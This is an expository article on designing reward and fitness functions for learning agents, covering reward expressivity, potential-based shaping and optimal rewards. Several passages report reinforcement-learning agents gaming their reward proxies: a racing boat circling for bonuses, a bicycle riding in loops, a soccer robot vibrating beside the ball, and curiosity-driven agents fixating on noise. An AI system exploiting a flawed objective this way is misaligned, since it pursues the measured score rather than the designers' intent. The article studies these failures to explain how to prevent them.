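# Designing reward and fitness functions for artificial agents

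## What reward and fitness functions are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, a rule called the reward function returns a number, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions leading to high totals become more frequent. In evolutionary computation, the designer runs whole candidates, which may be controllers, simulated bodies or pieces of code. A rule called the fitness function gives each candidate one score, and the designer keeps the high scorers and makes varied copies of them. In both cases the designer chooses the function and a search looks for high scores, but the search does nothing to preserve qualities the function doesn't measure.

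### An agent in a small grid

A standard textbook example, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, is a grid of four columns and three rows. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell. The top-right cell is the goal, the cell directly below it is a fire, and one cell in the middle is a wall. The cells are the states, and the moves up, down, left and right are the actions. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent receives a reward of +1 for entering the goal, −1 for entering the fire, and 0 for every other move. The episode ends when the agent enters the goal or the fire. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses this grid with a 0.35 chance that a move slips sideways.

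The agent's learning algorithm tries to make the return large, which is the sum of rewards with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

If $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortest route to the goal has a return of $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$, because its five moves earn rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. A route with two wasted moves returns 0.531. An agent that bumps against the edge of the start cell forever gets 0, and one that walks straight into the fire, four moves away, gets −0.729. Two non-zero rewards are therefore enough to rank every possible behaviour. If moves can slip, the ranking uses the expected return, which is the average over chance.

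Researchers call this setting a Markov decision process. "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A Markov reward function has the same restriction.

For the algorithm, the sign of the reward is purely a convention. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes the reward used for DeepMind's 2016 Go program, which was 0 on every move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Multiplying that reward by −1, with the rest of the code unchanged, would flip the sign of every policy's return and so reverse the ranking of policies. The same training would then produce an expert at losing. If the program trains against copies of itself, those copies are also trying to lose, so losing takes skill. A Reversi program trained with the flipped reward would master the separate game of Anti-Reversi.

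Even a reward of "+1 for a win" in Go required a decision about what counts as a win. Different rule sets can, in rare cases, produce different winners. Mathewson notes that the programmers had to adopt one that yields a computable score for any finished game, and they used the Tromp-Taylor rules.

### A number per step or a number per life

A fitness function would instead score the policy's whole run through the grid. The textbook section *13.2 Evolutionary Algorithms* describes a policy as a controller that one evaluates by running it in the environment a number of times. On the grid, an evolutionary algorithm would run the policy to the end, record 0.656 or −0.729, and move on to the next candidate.

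Reward therefore arrives while the agent is still acting, and fitness arrives when the run is over. Reward changes a single agent's policy, whereas fitness determines whether a candidate stays in the population and has descendants, without changing the candidate itself. Reward also provides more information, since a run of 1,000 steps yields 1,000 rewards, each attached to a particular state and action, but only one fitness score. In the grid, the agent receives the −1 on the step that enters the fire, while a fitness of −0.729 does not show which of the four moves was at fault.

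A fitness function is less demanding to design than a reward function because it doesn't have to assign a value to each step and sum them. It can score anything measurable about the finished candidate, such as how far a body travelled. The two can also be nested. Mathewson describes a line of research in which the agent computes its own reward during its lifetime, while evolution builds that reward function in an outer loop. Work on optimal reward functions formalizes this arrangement.

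The information advantage of reward shrinks when nearly all the rewards are zero. Go's reward is sparse in this sense, because a game of a couple of hundred moves gives only one informative number, at the end. A dense reward gives informative numbers along the way. OpenAI trained its program for the team video game Dota on a weighted sum of many signals from the game, with weights chosen by people who knew the game well. It also trained a version on wins and losses alone, which learned about ten times more slowly and partly stalled midway, according to the OpenAI report that Mathewson quotes. However, the agent can collect the reward from each added term without winning, and the theory of shaping (extra reward for partial progress) is largely about when this does no harm.

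### Reward, value and goal

A value function is the agent's learned estimate of the return that will follow from a state. In the grid, entering the cell to the left of the goal gives no reward, but that cell's value should be 1 because the next move can earn +1. The value of the start should be 0.656. The designer writes the reward function, whereas the agent has to learn its value function from experience and may get it wrong.

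Suppose the designer moves the +1 to another cell after training. The reward function changes immediately, but the value function stays the same until new experience corrects it, so an agent that follows it will walk to the old cell, which no longer gives a reward. Psychologists use this gap to test rats. In the version described in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), the experimenter moves the water in a maze. If the rat stops visiting the old spot after minimal retraining, researchers take that as evidence of a goal; if it keeps going there, the behaviour looks like habit.

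"Goal" is the most loosely used of these words. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that the field uses it both for maximising return and for accomplishments such as grasping a spoon. Abel and Ho propose a tidier usage, borrowed from linguistics, in which reward is notation and its meaning is a preference over ways of behaving. On this view, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing when they rank behaviours the same way.

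In the grid, doubling every reward does not change how policies rank. Adding 0.2 to the reward for every move, perhaps to encourage the agent to keep moving, changes the ranking. The five-move route now returns about 1.475, while wandering forever returns $0.2/(1-0.9) = 2$. The best policy therefore never enters the goal, and the designer has specified a new objective while apparently adjusting the old one.

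### Which goals a reward can express

Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Most work in reinforcement learning assumes this, though whether it is true depends on what counts as a goal.

If the goal is one fixed policy, a reward function can trivially express it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a construction in which the agent receives +1 whenever it takes that policy's action and −1 otherwise. But a designer who can write this reward already knows the policy and hardly needs an agent to learn it.

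Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from something richer. A goal, for them, is a preference over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. One policy beats another if, from some point on, the designer always prefers the histories it tends to produce. They then prove that a Markov reward can represent such a preference exactly when it obeys five axioms:

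- Completeness: of any two prospects, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: if an apple is better than a banana, then a coin toss for an apple or chocolate is better than the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: given three prospects in order of preference, some weighted coin toss between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
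- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step $t$ in front of two prospects multiplies the gap between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on $t$.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the first four, which guarantee a utility $u$ for every history. That almost suffices. One could define the reward for a step as the rise in utility it brings, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, except that computing this takes a memory of the entire history $h$. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory, because it lets utility unroll one step at a time:

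$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The resulting reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive number, which is why doubling the reward was harmless in the grid but adding 0.2 was not. The preferences also determine the discount, which may vary from step to step.

Some ordinary goals break these axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis gives up goals with incomparable parts, and Bowling and colleagues give the example of justice and mercy, which some philosophers refuse to rank. Hard limits are a more practical case. Suppose a delivery robot must keep its expected accident risk at or below 1%. Plan A earns 1 at no risk and plan B earns 10 at a risk of 2%, so the designer chooses A. If each plan is instead mixed half and half with staying at home, which earns nothing and risks nothing, the mixture with A earns 0.5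 and the mixture with B earns 5 at a risk of exactly 1%. The designer then switches to B, which the independence axiom forbids. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the related point that, because animals' bodily variables have lethal limits, a drive works more like a minimum to satisfy than a sum to maximise.

*The Reward Hypothesis is False* rejects the hypothesis on the basis of cases like these, and proves that no scalar Markov reward can express certain multi-objective, risk-averse and "modal" tasks. Its disagreement with Bowling and colleagues is mostly about what counts as a "goal". Someone who thinks a rational goal must satisfy the axioms can dismiss the counterexamples, but that won't persuade someone who wants a 1% ceiling on accidents. The conditional form of the hypothesis is more useful to a designer because it identifies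 which requirement a given goal violates.

Abel and colleagues consider three ways a designer might define a task in a particular environment: as a set of acceptable policies, as an ordering of policies from better to worse, or as an ordering of trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. For each kind of task, they prove that there is at least one case where no Markov reward function can express the task in its environment.

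Their smallest example has two states and two actions. Picture two rooms, left and right, with buttons 1 and 2 in each, and an agent that passes to the other room whichever button it presses. The task is to press different buttons in the two rooms. Write $V_{12}$ for the return of the policy that presses 1 on the left and 2 on the right. Visits to each room do not depend on the buttons, so each return is a left-room part plus a right-room part, and therefore

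$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}$$

If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, so no Markov reward can produce this ranking. The ranking violates the axiom of temporal γ-indifference, under which an earlier step may shrink the gap between two continuations but must never reverse it. Here, the better button on the right depends on which button the agent pressed on the left.

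Adding memory to the state solves this problem. If the state includes the last button pressed, the task is easy to express as a reward of 1 whenever the new press differs. Reward machines, which are small automata that track what has happened so far, add this memory systematically. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent must carry ore to a market, where it receives a reward of 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum. The correct reward depends on which ore the agent picked up earlier, so the machine stores that information, and ordinary learning algorithms can then run unchanged. Many tasks that seem impossible to express with a reward function can therefore be expressed once the state includes the necessary information.

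Tasks that no Markov reward function can express are common, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm, based on linear programming, that either returns a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. It requires a full description of the environment, which designers seldom have. Designers who are unsure of the environment can't always choose a reward function that covers the possibilities, because a task may be expressible in each of two environments without any single reward function working in both.

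### Hackable proxies

A designer may write a different reward function even when a suitable one exists. The one they write is then a proxy for the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when a search raises the proxy through behaviour the designer did not want. The best-known case is a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonuses and ignored the course.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea exact. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

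$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, some change of policy improves one score and worsens the other. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy counts only the attic.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
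| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together, while the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. A designer who watched only the stage of training that goes from no cleaning to a clean attic would still trust the proxy, because both rewards rise.

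A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom does better. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy and lower on the true reward. But the pair becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic with probability one half, and otherwise cleans nothing, scores 0.5 on both measures. One that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so switching from the kitchen to the attic policy raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward.

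Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stationary policies (those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state), including randomised ones, an unhackable pair of reward functions must be either equivalent or trivial. Equivalent reward functions rank every policy identically, and a pair is trivial if one of the functions gives every policy the same return. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of visit counts. Unless the two directions coincide, some small changes to the policy raise one return and lower the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not avoid this, because both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction.

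When the set of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to the true reward nor trivial. But there can be little room to simplify the reward. In one environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, a simplified reward could give two of the policies equal value, but giving three equal value made the reward constant.

This definition is strict because it counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even when they disagree only about some excellent behaviour with a low proxy score, which training on the proxy would be unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and add that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Pan and colleagues, whose experiments they cite, found hacking in five of nine settings with hand-made proxies. In some runs, the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapsed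 as the proxy kept climbing.

The theorem implies that a designer can't write a reward for a narrow task and count on it never to conflict with everything else people care about. The narrow reward and a reward that captured those other concerns would rank some policies in opposite ways, so safety has to come from something other than the proxy. Skalse and colleagues suggest limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation. They also recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy separately before deployment.

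## A simulated bicycle and the theory of reward shaping

An agent that never succeeds by chance learns nothing from a sparse reward, so designers add extra rewards to guide it, a practice called shaping. The standard example of shaping gone wrong is a simulated bicycle from the late 1990s. A year later, a theorem established which added rewards are safe in every environment.

### The bicycle that circled its start

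In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave a learning agent the task of balancing a bicycle, and then of balancing it while riding to a goal. At each time step the agent received the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars, and the angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration of the bicycle's tilt. It then chose one of nine combinations of handlebar torque and sideways shift of the rider's weight.

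When the task was only to balance, the reward was 0 at every step and −1 for a fall. Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* gives these values for the same task, with a discount factor of 0.99. At that discount, a fall 100 steps away is worth about −0.37 and one 300 steps away about −0.05, so the agent does better the longer it delays a fall, and best if it never falls. The reward does not indicate how to steer. Learning ended when the agent could stay upright for 1,000 seconds, or 2.8 kilometres.

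Randløv's own account for a Danish physics magazine, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (1998), reports that this took about 500 falls on average. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. She later roughly halved the learning time without changing the reward, by letting the agent also learn which actions tend to work well after one another.

A beginner that can't yet balance gets an informative −1 for falling on every early attempt, but it will practically never reach a distant goal and collect the reward for arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal, and in their first experiments they did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Randløv and Alstrøm noted that their reward function rewarded this behaviour.

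Suppose the bonus is proportional to progress towards a distant goal, and the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres. Each lap brings it 60 metres closer to the goal, which earns a bonus, and then takes it 60 metres away again without penalty. At 2.8 metres per second a lap takes a little over a minute, and the agent can keep circling for as long as it stays upright. Riding straight to the goal would earn the bonus faster, but the agent would have to steer towards the goal as well as balance, and the bonus would stop on arrival.

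*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reports the same kind of fault in a soccer robot. Its designers rewarded it for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. Lumen Learning's *Reinforcement* explains that the psychologist B. F. Skinner rewarded successive approximations of a target behaviour. A rat that has to press a lever might first earn food for facing it, then only for approaching it, and then only for touching it. The trainer stops rewarding the earlier approximations once the animal has moved past them. Staged fitness functions in artificial evolution raise their requirements in a similar way, but the bicycle's bonus was never withdrawn.

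### A loop that pays

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to four cells in a row, with a goal beyond the last one. A move between cells in either direction has a reward of −1, the move into the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. To encourage the agent to reach the goal quickly, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every forward move between cells, which raises it to 2. The total reward for a step forward followed by a step back therefore rises from −2 to 2 − 1 = 1.

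| Route from the first cell | Original reward | Bonus of 3 forward | Bonus of 3 forward, charge of 3 back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Ten loops, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| A thousand loops, then the goal | −1,903 | 1,106 | −1,894 |

With the forward bonus alone, each extra loop adds 1 to the score, so the agent never has a reason to finish, even if the prize is raised from 100 to a million. Subtracting 3 for each step back makes each loop lower the score by 2 again. Every route in the last column scores exactly 9 more than it did under the original reward, so the routes rank in their original order.

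The designer can get the last column by assigning the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the cells and another 9 to the goal, then rewarding the agent on every move with the change in that number. The agent can't gain from a loop, because it returns to the number it started with. The same idea would have fixed the soccer robot's behavior. Assigning 1 to having the ball and 0 to not having it would make the reward 1 for winning the ball and -1 for losing it, and the robot would gain nothing by vibrating beside it.

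### The theorem

Ng and colleagues generalised this. A potential function $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, the designer adds to the original reward the amount

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem is that, for any potential function, this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

The proof is mostly cancellation. Take a run through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ and add up the discounted shaping rewards. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$, and the second contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The two terms in $\Phi(s_1)$ cancel, and the same happens at every later state, so that after $T$ steps only the ends remain:

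$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term shrinks to zero if the run continues forever, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. The shaped return is then the original return minus $\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, preserving both the ranking of policies and the gaps between them. A policy that fell short of the best by 0.1 still falls short by 0.1, which matters because real learners rarely reach the optimum.

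The same holds for individual actions. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, which shifts the values of all actions in a state equally, so the best action stays the same. Klassen's slides prove the theorem in this form by subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation that defines $Q$.

The $\gamma$ in $F$ is easy to leave out, but without it the agent can again gain reward by going in loops. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent steps from a potential of 0 to a potential of 3 and back. If the shaping reward is the plain difference in potential, the agent gains 3 on the first step and loses 3 on the second, which is discounted to 2.7, so it gains 0.3 per loop. With the correct formula, it gains 2.7 on the first step and loses 3 on the second, which is also discounted to 2.7, so the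 two cancel.

Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value function itself. In the grid of the previous section, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the start has a value of 0.656 and the next cell on the shortest route has a value of 0.729. With these values as the potential, the first correct move earns $0.9 \times 0.729 - 0.656 = 0$, while bumping into the edge earns about −0.066. The agent loses reward immediately for every mistake and none for a correct move, so it no longer needs to look ahead. A designer who knew the optimal value function would already have solved the problem, so the practical advice is to use a rough guess at it.

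### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a designer adds a reward that is not of the potential form, someone can construct an environment and an original reward for which the addition makes the agent's best policy a bad one. They describe the condition as necessary in the sense that other changes may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe, as before.)

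The converse still allows other additions to be harmless in some environments. Adding 0.2 to each move made wandering the best policy in the grid, but in a game that always lasts exactly 50 moves, it would add the same total to every policy and leave the best one unchanged. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* add that the proof relies on a completeness assumption about the environment's dynamics, which Jenner and colleagues weakened in 2022. So a designer who knows the environment well has more freedom than the theorem seems to allow, and recent methods use that freedom.

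### What shaping did in gridworlds

To see whether rough guesses help, Ng and colleagues used a square grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. Each step costs 1. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so an agent heading for the goal gains about 0.8 cells per step. Dividing the remaining distance by 0.8 gives an estimate of the steps left, and the potential is minus that estimate:

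$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{\text{distance to goal}}{0.8}$$

They compared learning with no shaping, with $\Phi_0$, and with $\tfrac{1}{2}\Phi_0$, which underestimates the remaining cost everywhere by a factor of two. Both potentials sped up learning, but $\Phi_0$ did so more.

In a second grid the agent had to visit four flags in order before going to the goal, five targets in all. Here the potential assumed that the targets were evenly spaced. If $t$ is the estimated number of steps to the goal and the agent has reached $n$ targets, then

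$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

The 0.5 places the agent halfway to its next target, so with two flags collected the potential is $-t/2$. This crude estimate also worked better than no shaping. The third condition in the comparison used a second potential with more carefully tuned estimates.

These tests are easy, because the value function of an empty grid is easy to guess. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that later studies reporting faster convergence mostly used gridworlds and other low-dimensional systems. Most successful robotics work used direct bonuses and penalties without the guarantee. Roboticists can watch the resulting behaviour and correct the weights, and may consider that enough.

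### Conditions that designers miss

The cancellation leaves a term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ at the end of a run. This term vanishes in an endless run, but many tasks end. Suppose a robot can end the episode through one of two exits. The first gives a reward of 1 and has a potential of 0, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 2. Without discounting, and starting from a potential of 0, the robot scores 1 at the first exit and 2 at the second, so it takes the wrong one. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, therefore set the potential of every terminal state to zero, a requirement they credit to Grześ (2017). The last step then cancels whatever the agent has gained from shaping. Klassen's goal had a potential of 9, which is harmless only because every finished run ends there. Subtracting 9 from all five potentials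 makes the goal's potential zero and changes no reward.

The leftover term also explains an apparent conflict with Bowling and colleagues, whose axioms make the reward unique up to multiplication by a positive constant. Those axioms apply to preferences over histories that can end at any point, and shaping changes how such histories rank.

Setting the potential to zero at the goal can make the shaped reward for reaching it negative. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, the state just before it has a potential of 5, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Stepping into the goal then gives 1 − 5 = −4, whereas standing still gives only −0.05 per step. The theorem still holds, because the discounted rewards for standing still forever total −5, which is worse than −4 by exactly the goal's reward of 1. But that total takes 161 steps to fall below −4, so an agent in training may well learn to avoid the goal. Müller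 and Kudenko keep their potentials between 0 and 0.9 when the goal's reward is 1, so that reaching it always gives at least 0.1.

Negative potentials can be misleading too. If the potential is minus the distance and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that stands still 10 cells from the goal earns $0.9 \times (-10) + 10 = 1$ on every step. Over an endless run, the discounted total is 10, the same total that shaping gives to every other policy from there. The estimates of a learner that has only looked a few steps ahead don't reflect that yet. Potential-based shaping can therefore slow learning, even though it can't change which policy is best.

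Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed how little the method adds in principle. Many learning algorithms keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ and, after each step, correct the entry in proportion to its error:

$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Suppose one learner receives no shaping but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry for state $s$. Writing its entries as $Q = \hat{Q} + \Phi$ turns the error into

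$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\,\hat{Q}(s',a') - \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

which is the error of a learner with estimates $\hat{Q}$ that does receive the shaping reward. The two make identical corrections throughout training. A potential is thus a first guess about which states are good, and experience overwrites it. With a table, the designer can simply fill in the guess. It is harder to make a newly built neural network start from a chosen $\Phi$, and there the shaping reward is the more convenient way to supply it.

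### Why shaping can't mend a wrong reward

Because shaping preserves the ranking of policies, it also preserves any errors in that ranking. Suppose the racing boat that circled to collect bonuses gets more reward for circling than for finishing, and a designer adds a potential that rises along the course. The boat would gain shaping reward on the part of its circle that runs forward and lose it on the rest, so circling would stay exactly as rewarding as before. The shaped and original rewards are equivalent in the terms of Skalse and colleagues, which is what a designer wants unless the original reward is a bad proxy.

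The potential also cannot replace the original reward. A designer might give the bicycle a potential for closeness to the goal but forget to reward arrival. If terminal states have zero potential, every policy then has the same return, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the agent has no reason to ride toward the goal. The guarantee needs an underlying true reward, however sparse, which the designer still has to write.

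### Bonuses for exploration

The original theorem assumes a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time, so a designer can improve the potential during training. The shaping rewards still cancel as long as the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the potential added when it entered.

Software can break this condition without anyone noticing. Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, and a stored shaping reward may come from an outdated potential. Others rescale rewards during training, so an amount added before the rescaling no longer matches the amount subtracted after it. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of changing rewards and examines when the guarantees still hold under these methods. He treats how the speed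 of change relates to the learner's stability as an open question.

Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, are harder to fit into the theory because what counts as unfamiliar depends on everything the agent has seen so far. Agents can also hack these bonuses. In the "noisy TV problem", an agent keeps watching something random because it never becomes familiar. In a version of this problem called "dancing with skulls", an agent seeks out danger in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are very rare.

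*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three earlier ways of making such bonuses safe. The first gives bonuses during an episode and takes them all back on the last step. The second takes each one back after a set delay. The third steadily shrinks the bonuses to zero before training ends. All three preserve the optimal policies, but in Montezuma's Revenge none of them did better than the unmodified bonus.

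One reason may be that discounting reduces the weight of later rewards, so the later a penalty comes, the larger it must be to cancel an early bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires a penalty of about 23,000 at the end.

ADOPS, a method from Forbes and colleagues, drops the requirement that the bonuses cancel. It keeps separate estimates of the game score and the bonus that will follow from each action, and changes the bonus only when it would lead the agent to prefer an action that isn't the best for the score. Suppose the best action has an expected score of 10 and will bring a bonus of 1, while another has an expected score of 8 and will bring a bonus of 5. The totals are 11 and 13, so the agent would choose the second action. ADOPS lowers that action's bonus until its total is just under 11. If the second action's bonus were only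 2, its total would be 10, and ADOPS would not change it.

Total bonuses may therefore differ from action to action, which potential-based shaping rules out. Forbes and colleagues prove that every non-trivial environment has safe bonuses that no potential of the earlier kind can express. This doesn't contradict the converse result from 1999, because that result concerned bonuses that must be safe in every environment, while ADOPS adapts to one environment as it learns. They report that ADOPS outperformed both the plain bonus and the earlier methods in Montezuma's Revenge. However, the proof uses the true values of actions, while the working version has only the agent's estimates, which are poor early in training.

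### Potentials from vision-language models

Shaping still requires a potential, which Müller and Kudenko derive using a small vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input. The agent first explores unguided and collects images. The model then receives random pairs of these images with a one-sentence description of the goal, and picks the image closer to the goal. From these choices, a second network learns to score each image so that the higher-scoring image in a pair is probably the one the model picked. The score, rescaled to the range from 0 to 0.9, serves as the potential. As the model makes new choices, the program updates the potential and recalculates all the stored shaping rewards, which avoids the problem of outdated rewards.

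Earlier work used such a score directly as the reward, which makes every error part of the agent's goal. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that agents trained on rewards from vision-language models often did worse than agents with only an exploration bonus. The more damaging errors seem to be false positives, in which the model rewards behaviour that doesn't follow the instruction. If the score is used as a potential instead, an undeserved high score attracts the agent for a while, but the agent loses the added reward when it leaves, so errors slow training without changing the best policy. This is why Müller and Kudenko could use small, cheap models with less accurate answers.

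They report that agents learned from fewer attempts with these potentials in two sets of simulated robot-arm tasks, Meta-World and Franka Kitchen, and that the gain depended on how accurate the model's answers were. The simulator also supplied a correct reward of 1 whenever the agent reached the goal. A robot in an ordinary kitchen would need another reliable way to detect that it had opened the right drawer.

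## A hungry and thirsty agent: rewards chosen by search and by people

Potential-based shaping preserves the policy that would be best for a learner with unlimited time and ability. Real learners have limited time and memory and see only part of their environment, so they may do better with a reward that has a different best policy. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested this by fixing a fitness function on a small task, training a learner with each of several thousand rewards, and checking which reward produced the fittest learner.

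### The task and the winning reward

The world is a six-by-six grid, divided by walls into four connected rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water. The simulation picks these corners at random at the start of each life. On each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent isn't thirsty. Eating relieves its hunger for one step. Drinking relieves its thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 on each later step.

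Fitness is the number of steps the agent spends not hungry in a life of 75,000 steps. Drinking doesn't add to fitness directly, but the agent can't eat while thirsty, and thirst returns after ten steps on average, so it has to keep going back and forth between food and water. After a ten-step walk from the water, the chance that it can still eat is only $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$.

The agent uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$. Its state consists of its location, hunger and thirst. The candidate rewards depend on hunger and thirst alone, so each consists of four numbers between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them, averaging fitness over many simulated lives and using the best learning and exploration rates they found for each. This reward gave the highest fitness:

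| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward that copied fitness would depend only on whether the agent was hungry. The winning reward is also slightly lower when a hungry agent is thirsty. This helps because Q-learning passes information backwards one step at a time. If only eating is rewarded, the agent can't learn that water is useful until the value of food has spread through the table along the whole route from the food to the water. With the thirst penalty, a hungry agent's reward rises from −0.05 to −0.01 as soon as it drinks.

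Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Under some other rewards, the agent spent far more time free of thirst but ate less because it stayed near the water. The lower row of the table is harder to interpret, since it gives a higher reward for being thirsty after a meal than for not being thirsty. Singh and colleagues left those two values out of their analysis of the penalty because the agent is almost always hungry.

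The small negative rewards for hunger also encourage the agent to explore. Its value estimates start close to zero. If every hungry step gives a reward of −0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, staying hungry forever is worth −1, so actions the agent has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't. Giving 0 for hunger and a positive reward for eating doesn't encourage exploration in this way, and the best reward function of that form did very badly. If the agent's life never ends, subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so reward functions that are equivalent in theory can lead to very different learning.

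In another experiment in the same paper, the food was in two boxes. The agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so nothing the agent did could raise its fitness until then. The best of 54,000 rewards made hunger less unpleasant while a box was half open, so the agent practised opening boxes. As soon as food appeared, it ate at a nearly constant rate. With the best fitness-based reward, the agent began to learn that opening boxes leads to food only after the food appeared.

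### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the idea as an equation. Let $A$ be a learning agent, $\mathcal{R}_A$ the set of rewards it could use, $P$ a probability distribution over environments, and $F(h)$ the fitness of a life history $h$. The optimal reward function is

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

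To evaluate a reward $r$, we draw an environment $E$, let the agent live there while learning from $r$, and score its whole life by $F$. The optimal reward has the highest average score. Because the score includes mistakes made while learning, a reward that helps the agent learn quickly can beat one that would eventually lead to better behaviour.

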